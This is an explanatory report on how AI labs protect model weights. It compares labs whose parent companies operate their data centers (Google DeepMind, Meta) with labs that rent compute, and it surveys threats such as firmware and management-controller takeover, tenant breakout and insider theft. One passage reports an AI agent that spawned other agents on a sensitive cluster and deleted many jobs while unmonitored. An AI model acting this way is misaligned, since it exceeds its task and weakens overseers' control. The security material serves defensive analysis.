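# Google DeepMind, Meta and company-owned training infrastructure: does common ownership reduce what an AI lab must trust?

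## What does a lab have to trust when it trains a model?

Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months in a data center. Google DeepMind trains on chips and in data centers that its parent company runs, and Meta's AI lab trains largely on clusters that Meta runs itself. Independent labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI are not part of a hyperscaler, a company that builds and runs data centers at very large scale. When they rent computing from one, they depend on staff they did not hire and on systems they cannot fully inspect. Some are building their own sites, partly to avoid this dependence. Google DeepMind and Meta seem to avoid it more easily through common ownership, in which the lab belongs to the same company as the operator, the organisation whose staff run the machines day to day. Whether common ownership reduces what the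 lab must trust depends on what "trust" covers.

The main thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which fill terabytes for a leading model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, explains that a copy is valuable to a thief because the weights carry the result of all the data, engineering and computing that went into them. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The stolen copy then works without its maker's safeguards or monitoring, and nobody can recall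 it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, citing a model from the French company Mistral and a language model from Meta that reached the open internet in early 2023.

RAND looked only at theft. Tampering corrupts the weights while leaving them in the lab's possession, so it may go unnoticed for longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading labs, aims to protect against both. It mainly considers a lab close to automating its own research, where a hostile state would have reason both to steal the model and to slow the lab's progress. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites research on "Rowhammer"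 attacks, which disturb memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. On graphics chips, such attacks can alter a model enough to make it substantially less accurate.

### The trusted computing base

In computer security, the parts of a system that have to work are called the trusted computing base. The US Department of Defense (1985) defined it as all the protection mechanisms in a system that together enforce a security policy, including hardware, software and firmware, the low-level software built into devices. The definition appeared in the department's criteria for rating computers that handled classified data, which many people knew as the Orange Book (Schaefer, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*). Designers were to draw the boundary of the base so that nobody had to trust anything outside it. They were also to keep the base simple, because confidence in it falls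 as the amount of code grows. Under the definition, the base also depends on administrators, because it enforces the right policy only if they enter the right settings, such as a user's clearance.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without compromising security. Suppose someone fetches a digitally signed message from a server that may not be trustworthy. If the server has altered the message, the signature check fails, so neither the server nor the network that carried the message is part of the base. The server can still withhold the message. Lampson and colleagues accept that a broken component may wrongly deny access, but it must never wrongly grant it.

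Encrypted weights on somebody else's disk are a similar case. As long as the keys are kept elsewhere, the disk's owner can delete the file but cannot read it. If the lab stores the same weights unencrypted on a disk it owns, that disk is part of the trusted computing base. A component belongs to the base because its failure breaks the rule, which here is that nobody copies the weights without permission. Neither definition mentions who owns the component.

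### From the building up

Disk encryption protects a model's weights less during training, because the chips have to compute with the weights, and ordinary hardware does this on unencrypted numbers. Many parts of the training system could then access the weights.

A lab has to trust the building and its power supply, because electronics give off signals through their power draw, sound and radio emissions. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. Many experts doubt that terabytes of weights could ever be stolen this way, but a key is short and may be all a thief needs.

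A lab must also trust its chips and boards. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a graphics chip does not clear its memory properly after a job, the next user may be able to read the previous user's data. This is an obvious concern for tenants, the users whose work runs on shared infrastructure. A manufacturer could also plant a hidden channel before the hardware arrives. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, AI data centers currently depend on some components made in China, which leaves them open to attack through their suppliers.

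A lab has to trust the firmware in the machines it trains on, which gets less attention than it deserves. Servers typically carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can install firmware and change how the machine starts up. An intruder who takes it over can plant code beneath the operating system, where it survives a disk wipe and can spy on everything running above it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that accelerators (the chips that do the training arithmetic), network cards and switches all bring their own firmware into the trusted computing base, and that a break-in at the management layer can spread across a whole cluster.

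The operating system controls the memory of every program on its machine. Tenants' programs usually run inside containers or virtual machines, which use software to isolate them from the host and from each other. In a breakout attack, as Guo and Tomlinson call it, a malicious program escapes this isolation and reads the memory of the host or of other tenants' programs, where the weights may be.

The job scheduler sits above the individual machines and assigns programs to them. Guo and Tomlinson place it in the management zone, alongside the tools that configure the entire system. It belongs there because anyone who controls the scheduler could start a copying program with the training job's own permissions. Taking control does not always require much skill. RAND mentions hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, that left the administration consoles of Kubernetes, a widely used scheduling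 system, open to the internet without a password.

The main risk in storage is stray copies. A long training run regularly saves checkpoints, each containing the model's weights at that moment. If a researcher copies one for an experiment and forgets about it, the security team may not know the copy exists. Encryption protects these copies only as long as the keys are safe, because a single person with the master keys can decrypt all of them.

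A lab must also trust administrators. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give a few people "break glass" access, an emergency route to all the relevant encryption keys. Some of these people work in legal or compliance roles and have little technical training. Attackers can also exploit the access of honest employees. In the LastPass breach, they exploited old software on an employee's personal computer, recorded what the employee typed, and used the stolen password to reach the password company's sensitive material.

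Finally, a lab must trust the people with physical access to the machines, including technicians, guards and cleaners. Attackers posing as overnight janitors once installed keystroke recorders at a Japanese bank's London office, and a cable with a hidden remote-control chip costs about $180. Confidential computing, hardware protection meant to keep data secret from a machine's administrators, does not yet solve this problem. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

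### The trust footprint and how to measure it

The trust footprint includes the trusted computing base plus all the people and organisations that could break the rule by misusing their access, such as a cleaner. For example, a chip is part of the base, and the footprint also includes the company that made it and the engineer there who could add a hidden flaw.

One can measure the footprint by counting organisations, people, or code and hardware, and the results can conflict. The number of organisations matters because each has its own commercial interests and answers to its own government. RAND notes that states may compel suppliers by law or reach secret agreements with them, and that an investor can use its stake to obtain access. The number of people is a better measure of exposure to bribery, blackmail and stolen passwords. The amount of code and hardware matters even if everyone is honest,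 because any of it may contain a mistake that an outsider can exploit.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND suggested letting staff work with the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying hard. This reduces the number of people who can steal the weights, but it adds the interface software to the trusted computing base.

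Changes in ownership produce the same kind of trade. A lab that leaves its cloud provider for its own building no longer has to trust the provider, but it may have to trust a construction firm, a guard company and equipment suppliers that the provider used to handle. If the provider buys the lab instead, the lab has fewer separate organisations to trust, but the same technicians still have access to the infrastructure.

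### Who the attacker is

How much of this a lab has to worry about depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker class it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
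| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers, logs of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
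| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

The scale covers insiders only from SL3 up. These are people who misuse the access their job gives them, or whose account or loyalty someone else has captured. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. Thiergart and colleagues compare an operation by OC5, the most capable class of attacker, to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and there was less agreement about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some of RAND's 32 interviewees thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

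RAND offered the levels as a rough guide and said they were not a compliance regime, though Google DeepMind refers to them in its safety commitments. They are now becoming more formal. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data center security. Estimates of the labs' progress are mostly guesswork. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, the director of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and added that none of this was public.

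RAND warns that strength against one type of attack does not make up for weakness against another, because each can be a separate path to the weights. A lab that owns its infrastructure no longer depends on an outside landlord, but it is no safer against a bribed technician of its own.

Still, independent labs have reasons to consider building their own data centers. A lab that rents can vet its own staff and encrypt its own files, but it has little say over whom the operator hires or which firmware the operator installs, and it cannot easily shield a building that another company designed. Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction and hardware purchasing among the things a lab must plan years ahead, because it cannot add them quickly later. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centers, in which users, model owners and operators each need protection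 from the others. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab seem to have what independent labs are trying to build, since for most of their training the company that owns the model also employs the operators and controls the machines.

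## Who owns, runs and shares the machines that Google DeepMind and Meta train on?

Neither lab owns the machines it trains on. Google DeepMind is part of Google, a subsidiary of the holding company Alphabet, and Meta's AI lab is a division of Meta Platforms. The parent company owns or leases the equipment and hires the people who run it. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report to the US securities regulator, has a single balance sheet for Meta and its subsidiaries, with $194.8 billion of property and equipment at the end of March. That total includes offices as well as data centers, and the data centers serve Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as well as the lab. The parent decides what share of its machines the lab gets and who else uses them.

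Google designs its own data centers, servers and AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) on which it trains its models. Meta owns some of its campuses and rents further capacity from companies such as Crusoe, which builds and runs data centers for AI. Meta will also run a very large campus in Louisiana called Hyperion, but will not own most of it.

| Layer | Google | Sites that Meta runs | Capacity that Meta rents |
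|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Google's own data centers, plus space in other companies' | Meta's own campuses and leased buildings; at Hyperion, a joint venture owned 80% by outside investors | The provider or its landlord |
| Chip design and manufacture | Google designs TPUs with Broadcom's help; TSMC makes them | Bought from Nvidia, AMD and Google; Meta also designs a chip for running finished models | Varies by contract |
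| Servers | Google designs the boards and network equipment | Meta's | Usually the provider's |
| Operating staff | Google's, with a landlord's staff around them at some sites | Meta's, including property management at Hyperion | The provider's |
| Other users | Google's products and Google Cloud customers, including Anthropic | Meta's products, and perhaps paying customers in future | Possibly the provider's other customers |

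### Google's buildings and chips

In an overview of its infrastructure security, last updated in June 2024, Google says it designs and builds its own data centers. It protects the server floors with biometric checks, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. It also keeps some servers in data centers that other companies operate. At those sites it adds its own biometric systems, cameras and metal detectors, independent of the operator's, and it controls the network connection. Unless it states otherwise, Google applies the same security controls at both kinds of site.

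Google's own cameras and door checks let it see who approaches its servers without relying on the landlord's records. Google must still trust the landlord, because the landlord's staff run the building. It is hard to tell how much this matters to Google DeepMind, since Google does not say how many servers it keeps in such buildings or whether any contain TPUs.

Google has published little about where it trains its models. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists TPUs as the training hardware but gives no location. In its 2025 technical report on the earlier Gemini 2.5, Google said it had spread the training across several data centers at once. Training this way exposes the weights to the technicians and guards at every building involved, and to the network between them.

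Google also designs its server boards, its network equipment and a security chip called Titan, which lets it verify that a device on its network is its own. It buys many of the components from vendors. Google says that it vets these vendors and works with them to audit the security of the parts. This reduces the risk of a bad component, but Google still has to trust the vendors.

Google designs the TPU, the US chip company Broadcom helps turn the design into something a factory can produce, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates it. Broadcom and TSMC are therefore both in the trust footprint, and neither shares a parent company with Google DeepMind. Google has more control over its chips than a lab that buys finished ones, because it knows what the chip should contain, but it still relies on others to make the chip match the design.

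### What Meta owns and what it leases

Meta has developed and operated data centers for more than 15 years, and it seems to have owned most of those it used in early 2026. Its property and equipment grew by $18.4 billion in the first three months of the year, while its assets under operating leases, or ordinary rentals, totaled only $23.3 billion.

Meta has, however, committed to leasing future buildings. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to the same accounts, puts the leases that it had signed but that had not yet begun at $182.9 billion. They cover data centers, network infrastructure and "colocations", in which a customer installs its own servers in a building that another company runs. Some last 30 years. By the end of June the total was about $279 billion, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta's future AI data center lease obligations jump 53%* (2026), and Meta signed roughly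 $68 billion more in July. The October 2026 filing put the total at $355.7 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026).

These sums add up payments over many years, so they are not directly comparable with the $194.8 billion of property, which is the value on Meta's balance sheet after depreciation. But they nearly doubled in half a year, and they mean that somebody else will legally own a large part of the space Meta uses in the 2030s.

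In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture to develop and own the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners are to cover about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Part of Blue Owl's money comes from debt sold to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors.

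Meta manages the construction and will manage the property. It has agreed to lease every facility on the campus once it is built, for an initial four years with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the venture under a guarantee for a fall in the campus's value, up to a cap. The $27 billion pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. That list doesn't include servers, so Meta presumably supplies and runs its own.

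Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus* (2025), an article written partly with AI, reports that the campus is intended for both training and inference (running a finished model for its users). The site was still under construction in July 2026. According to Deutscher's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026), it will have 11 buildings with millions of graphics chips and draw 5 gigawatts of power, enough for more than 4 million homes.

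Deutscher reports that in 2026 Meta agreed to buy millions of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Meta's own chip, the MTIA 300, is for inference, so Meta depends on other companies to design as well as manufacture the chips it trains on. One of those companies, Google, owns a rival lab, Google DeepMind.

### The capacity Meta rents

Meta (2025) told investors in its third-quarter results that it would meet its growing needs by building its own infrastructure and by contracting with cloud providers. When Meta rents from a cloud provider, the provider's staff normally look after the machines, so Meta is in much the same position as Anthropic or OpenAI.

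The scale of this renting is only partly visible. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.7 billion in non-cancelable contracts, excluding leases. It described them as mostly for third-party cloud capacity and for servers, network infrastructure, data centers and consumer hardware such as headsets. It did not name the cloud providers or say how much would go to them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that the total had reached $454.5 billion by the October filing, most of it tied to AI infrastructure. 金融界 reports that about $121.4 billion of this spending falls due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion in the filing three months earlier.

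Meta may also have to buy up to $14.7 billion of further cloud capacity over five years. Meta says this obligation shrinks if the provider sells the capacity to other customers. Some of the machines available to Meta under this contract could therefore be part of the provider's general stock, next to machines that serve other customers.

Crusoe is a clearer example. In June 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Meta had agreed to take about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity at two Crusoe sites, in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. Crusoe specialises in building and running data centers, so its staff probably operate at least the buildings. It is unclear whether they will also administer the servers or whether Meta will train models there. Crusoe also has campus deals with Oracle, Microsoft and Google, so Google and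 Meta share a supplier.

Meta signed cloud contracts in 2025 with CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out AI chips, and reportedly with Google Cloud. Under such contracts, the provider operates the machines. Public reports don't identify any of the three contracts as specifically for training. A company could rent capacity for inference or for its advertising systems and keep its own clusters free for training. Renting for inference would still put a complete copy of the model on machines that another company runs, and those weights are as valuable to a thief as the weights of a model in training.

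It is unclear how much of this rented capacity Meta used for Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) called its "first frontier model" in October 2026. If Meta trained the model entirely on its own clusters, the provider's staff had no part in the training. The contracts suggest that Meta may train later models at least partly on rented machines.

### Why operation matters more than title

If Meta runs the servers at Hyperion as expected, a technician who opens a rack to replace a failed accelerator during a training run will answer to Meta, although Blue Owl's funds own most of the building. At a cluster that Meta rents in the ordinary way, the technician answers to the provider. The provider's administrators also control the firmware and the baseboard management controllers, and they could use that access to copy the weights without any ownership stake.

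Blue Owl's 80% stake gives its funds a claim on rent and on the value of the campus, but does not by itself give anyone a login or a key to the server rooms. RAND's warning that an investor can use its stake to obtain access still applies, but the investor would have to get that access from Meta or through the terms of the lease, and Meta's announcement does not describe any right of inspection. A rented cluster adds far more to the trust footprint than a building with an outside owner does, if the footprint is measured by who could copy the weights.

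Legal ownership of the building matters somewhat over a longer period. Meta has committed to only four years at first, and if it left, it would have to remove or wipe its equipment before a new tenant arrived. It might also hesitate to pay for expensive security features, such as shielding against radio emissions, in a building it could soon give up. But Meta manages the construction, so it can have those features built in from the start.

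Even where Meta is the operator, it relies partly on outside workers. Data Center Frontier names three general contractors at Hyperion (Mortenson, Turner and DPR) and expects the workforce to exceed 5,000 at the peak of construction. Any of these workers could, in principle, hide a device in a wall or a cable duct before the first server arrives. Meta expects the finished campus to support more than 500 operational jobs but does not specify whether it or its contractors will employ those workers. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, is building three gas-fired generating units, largely to serve the campus. A utility could interrupt a training run but would have great difficulty copying a model.

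Google's third-party sites fall somewhere between Hyperion and a rented cluster. Google runs the servers and the landlord runs the building, so the landlord's technicians are close to the machines but don't have administrative control of them. The building's physical security matters more for AI than for many other kinds of work, because Google encrypts communication between its cloud workloads but exempts some high-performance ones whose traffic stays inside a physically secured data center. Anyone who gets past that security may find unencrypted data on the cables.

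### Who else uses the machines

Google designed its infrastructure to be shared. A system called Borg assigns programs to machines, both for Google's own services, such as Gmail and YouTube, and for the virtual machines in which cloud customers run their software. Google says it spreads data from consumers, businesses and Google itself across tens of thousands of similar machines. It reserves machines for a single customer only in special cases, such as when a cloud customer pays for a dedicated server.

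That describes the fleet in general and does not establish whether a Gemini training run ever shares a machine with a customer's program. A large run probably fills whole clusters of TPUs, which would keep other programs off those chips until it ends. Customers would still depend on the same scheduler, key management services and staff as Google DeepMind. Whether technical isolation can separate customers from Google DeepMind well enough is a question for later, but common ownership does not remove them. If anything, it brings them in, because the parent company sells computing power.

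Some of those customers compete with Google DeepMind. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs through Google Cloud. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026), which carries a CNN report, also mentions Anthropic's multibillion-dollar computing deals with Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. Google's technicians may therefore maintain the hardware that trains Gemini and the hardware that trains its rival Claude. Google has a strong reason to keep both customers safe, and both labs depend on the honesty of many of the same people.

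Meta long had no comparable outside customers because it used its data centers for its own products. At the shareholder meeting in May 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies were asking almost every week to buy computing power at a premium. He said Meta had not sold any because it had a use for all of it, but that it could sell some if it had overbuilt. On July 1, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta planned to sell its excess capacity. Deutscher notes that the company was still deciding between renting out computing power and offering access to AI models that it hosts.

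Selling access to a hosted model and renting out computing power carry quite different security risks. A customer of a hosted model sends it text and gets text back, but never runs a program on Meta's machines. A customer who rents computing power brings its own code, which may contain an attack on the isolation between tenants. Later that month Zuckerberg told investors that he expected a much higher margin on "selling intelligence" than on selling computing power directly (Fortune, 2026). If Meta pursues the higher margin, it may end up with fewer outside programs on its machines than the first reports suggested.

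In the same month, Meta was in talks to lease capacity to Anthropic. The New York Times, citing three people with knowledge of the discussions, valued the possible deal at up to $10 billion over two years. A source told CNN that any such figures were speculative, and both companies declined to comment. ServerNews' *Anthropic ведёт переговоры с Meta✴ об аренде её вычислительных мощностей* (2026), a Russian summary of the Times report, adds that Anthropic had approached Meta in June and that the talks concerned a Meta data center in Georgia. The talks were at an early stage, with no guarantee of a deal, and there seems to be no public report of how they ended.

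A deal would have brought Meta closer to Google's position of running machines for a competitor. The effect on Meta's own lab would have depended on how the machines were divided. If Anthropic took over whole buildings and Meta trained elsewhere, the two labs would have shared little beyond some of Meta's staff and management systems. If they trained in the same clusters, a rival's software would have run alongside that of Meta's lab because the parent company had decided to earn money from its spare chips.

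## What does a lab stop having to trust when it belongs to the operator?

A lab that rents computing power has to consider whether the operator might take its weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this question about Anthropic in a November 2025 post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Habryka (2025) argued that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers, the companies whose machines it uses. He imagined a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordering a team to copy Anthropic's model, Claude. The team could alter the building's entry records, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it chose and read the weights from that machine's memory.

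Habryka inferred from the many cloud regions offering Claude that the copies serving customers were in ordinary data centers, which lack the precautions of data centers built for government secrets. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends ways to protect models from the people who operate the machines, and Habryka took these recommendations as a sign that Anthropic's providers did not yet follow them. The paper is only indirect evidence of this, because it describes how to design such systems and does not report an audit of any data center.

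He complained that Anthropic had promised more. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for its more capable models. Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers trying to steal the weights, including corporate espionage teams, but it excluded "sophisticated insiders". Before that version took effect in May 2025, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones under a state's control.

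### Are a provider's employees insiders?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else, without exception. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even on an executive's orders. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

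Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, called the scenario out of scope for the same reason. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

The exclusion covers Habryka's scenario only if a provider's staff count as insiders. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A technician who services the servers would seem to qualify, if another company's technician can be an insider at all. Karnofsky thought it natural to count another company's staff as insiders and pointed to a US government definition that seemed to support this. Habryka said he had asked between 5 and 15 people and that Karnofsky's reading was idiosyncratic. A commenter who searched RAND's report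 on securing weights found that it almost always illustrated insider threats with a company's own employees, though one phrase seemed to allow others to count.

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had asked had expected it to cover 50 to 100. Both figures are rough guesses. Karnofsky replied that most of the people who met the definition would be inside Anthropic, and that he did not think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation was irrelevant because a thief would act without it. Karnofsky was counting the people Anthropic allows to handle the weights, while Habryka was counting those who could get at a machine that holds them. The trust footprint has to include Habryka's group unless some technical barrier stops them. One commenter argued that Amazon's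 Nitro system is such a barrier.

Karnofsky later said that he considered provider employees with physical access, but no authorised access to the weights, to be among the attackers Anthropic had promised to resist. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. This is hard to reconcile with his first answer. If those employees are in scope, Anthropic needs a defence against them and cannot rely on the exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

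Anthropic's later policies have not settled whether a compute provider's staff count as insiders. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February, dropped the fixed lists of required controls, although the company said it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In a risk report the same month, Anthropic still aimed to stop corporate espionage but excluded sophisticated insiders. It again defined which insiders are sophisticated without saying whether a provider's staff are among the insiders. Habryka had suggested an explicit exception for compute providers, a different word, or a clear definition. Anthropic's (2026) summary of policy changes up to version 3.3 in May mentions none of these.

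The next risk report kept the exclusion, according to a security writer's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that its exposure grows as it adds computing from providers whose security varies in maturity.

A lab that belongs to the operator appears to escape this dispute. Four claims support common ownership: the operator is not a rival company with a motive to steal the weights; one employer vets and disciplines everyone near them; that employer can inspect door records, cameras and administrators' logs directly; and it can design security as a whole, from the chip to the scheduler.

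### A rival as the landlord

Six months after Habryka's post, Anthropic rented computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns a competing lab. SpaceX had acquired Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of the Grok models, as a wholly owned subsidiary in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. In May it agreed to provide Anthropic with all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would keep using a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2. But SpaceX's stock-market filing, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, describes Anthropic's capacity as spread across both, so the two labs may share Colossus 2.

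SpaceX therefore has a motive to copy Claude that a neutral provider would lack. It also has a strong reason not to, because Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

A rival that owns the machines can also harm a lab by taking them back. Musk reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Fortune (2026) that whoever controls the data center controls how AI is applied. Withdrawing the machines could stop a training run, but it adds nothing to the trust footprint because it does not reveal the weights. Google DeepMind faces no competitor with that power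 at Google's own sites, though its parent could still move chips to other products.

Some operators don't need to steal a lab's weights because they already have access to them. A lab's exposure to the operator it rents from therefore depends partly on what it has agreed to hand over. While the US Federal Trade Commission was examining cloud companies' investments in AI labs, The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic but did not get its weights.

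The value of this benefit depends on how likely such a theft is. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected on Twitter that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, and that Microsoft, if caught, would lose far more in market value than it could gain.

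Habryka replied with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude made this 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught was 10%. The theft would then add about 3% to the company's expected value, so on purely financial grounds it would be worthwhile unless getting caught cost more than about 30% of the company's value. The result depends heavily on the chance of detection, which is the number an outsider knows least about. If that chance were 50%, a loss of 6% would be enough to deter the company. Habryka also pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence that large companies sometimes take such risks.

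Karnofsky's doubts concerned the AI of 2025. The threat has probably grown since then, because a leading model is now worth more to a competitor. According to the reviewer's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 report, theft also becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes the easier ways of extracting a model's abilities. Agreements between labs could reduce the threat. Anthropic suggests in its industry-wide recommendations that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

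Common ownership removes the operator's corporate motive to steal the model, because the parent company already owns it. It does not change the motives of individual employees. The benefit also applies only where the parent runs the machines. If Meta puts a model on machines it reportedly rents from Google Cloud, it must trust the owner of Google DeepMind, a competitor, as Anthropic does.

### One employer

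Under common ownership, one company hires, vets and dismisses both researchers and technicians. Outside providers vet and fire people too, and a hyperscaler probably has more practice at it than a young lab. But a parent company has more reason to pay for careful vetting, because a technician who stole the model would be stealing the company's own, whereas a provider would lose a customer and some of its reputation.

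This benefit covers only the company's own employees. Outside contractors are building Meta's Hyperion campus, and landlords' staff work around Google's servers at some sites. A lab also has suppliers unrelated to its data centers. In April 2026, according to the review of Anthropic's August report, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including one called Mythos Preview. They did not reach the weights. Roughly 50,000 people also gave feedback on Anthropic's models through vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic would have faced these problems even if it had owned every data center it used.

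Sharing an employer with the technicians also doesn't guarantee the lab a say in how they are vetted. Google's managers hire technicians for a shared fleet of machines and may apply one standard to all of it. A large tenant could negotiate for specially vetted staff on its machines, and might then get stricter checks than a lab that accepted its parent's usual ones.

### Doors, cameras and logs

Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had access to its providers' cameras or had tamper-proof records of who had approached its machines. Even with such records, he wrote, Anthropic could do little to confirm that the machines were where the provider said they were, or that the cameras covered them.

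Most of the controls Anthropic has published are ones a renter can apply without the provider's help. In its February risk report, Anthropic lists physical attacks among the six types of attack it considers and describes ten notable controls. For example, a second employee has to approve requests for the weights, only approved devices can log in to systems that hold them, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. None of the ten deals with the doors or cameras of a data center. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments, which could slow a thief who sent the weights over the network but would not stop one who carried a drive out of the building.

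Google and Meta can examine their own buildings' records without negotiating for access, so an investigator can combine evidence that a renter and a provider would normally hold separately. Suppose someone enters a server room at 3 a.m. and, ten minutes later, an administrator's account logs in to a training machine through its baseboard management controller. Each event might look routine alone, but together they would be suspicious if nobody had requested a repair.

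The lab benefits only if someone makes that comparison and tells the people responsible for the weights. Separate departments may run the buildings, the servers and the lab, and each may keep its records to itself. A company can also have the right to collect information but not collect it. The August review describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

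At a rented site, Google or Meta would have to ask the provider for its records like any other customer. Google keeps part of the advantage of ownership in other companies' buildings by installing its own cameras and door checks.

### From the chip to the scheduler

If the provider installs the firmware on rented servers and the renter holds the encryption keys, the renter has to decide whether to release a key to a machine whose firmware it did not install. A company that controls both can build a firmware check into its fleet. A security chip on each server could verify the firmware, the key service could withhold keys from any machine that failed, and the scheduler could send training jobs only to machines that passed.

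Google is in the best position to reduce what its AI lab must trust because it designs much of its own hardware and wrote its own scheduler. Meta buys its training chips and has to plan around the security features and firmware their makers supply.

A company can also prevent weak sites by using a single design and the same rules across all the sites it operates. When several providers hold copies of the same model, a thief needs to break into only one. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centers were considerably less secure than Amazon's or Google's, though he said he was really not confident of this. Meta gives up some consistency each time it places a model with another cloud provider.

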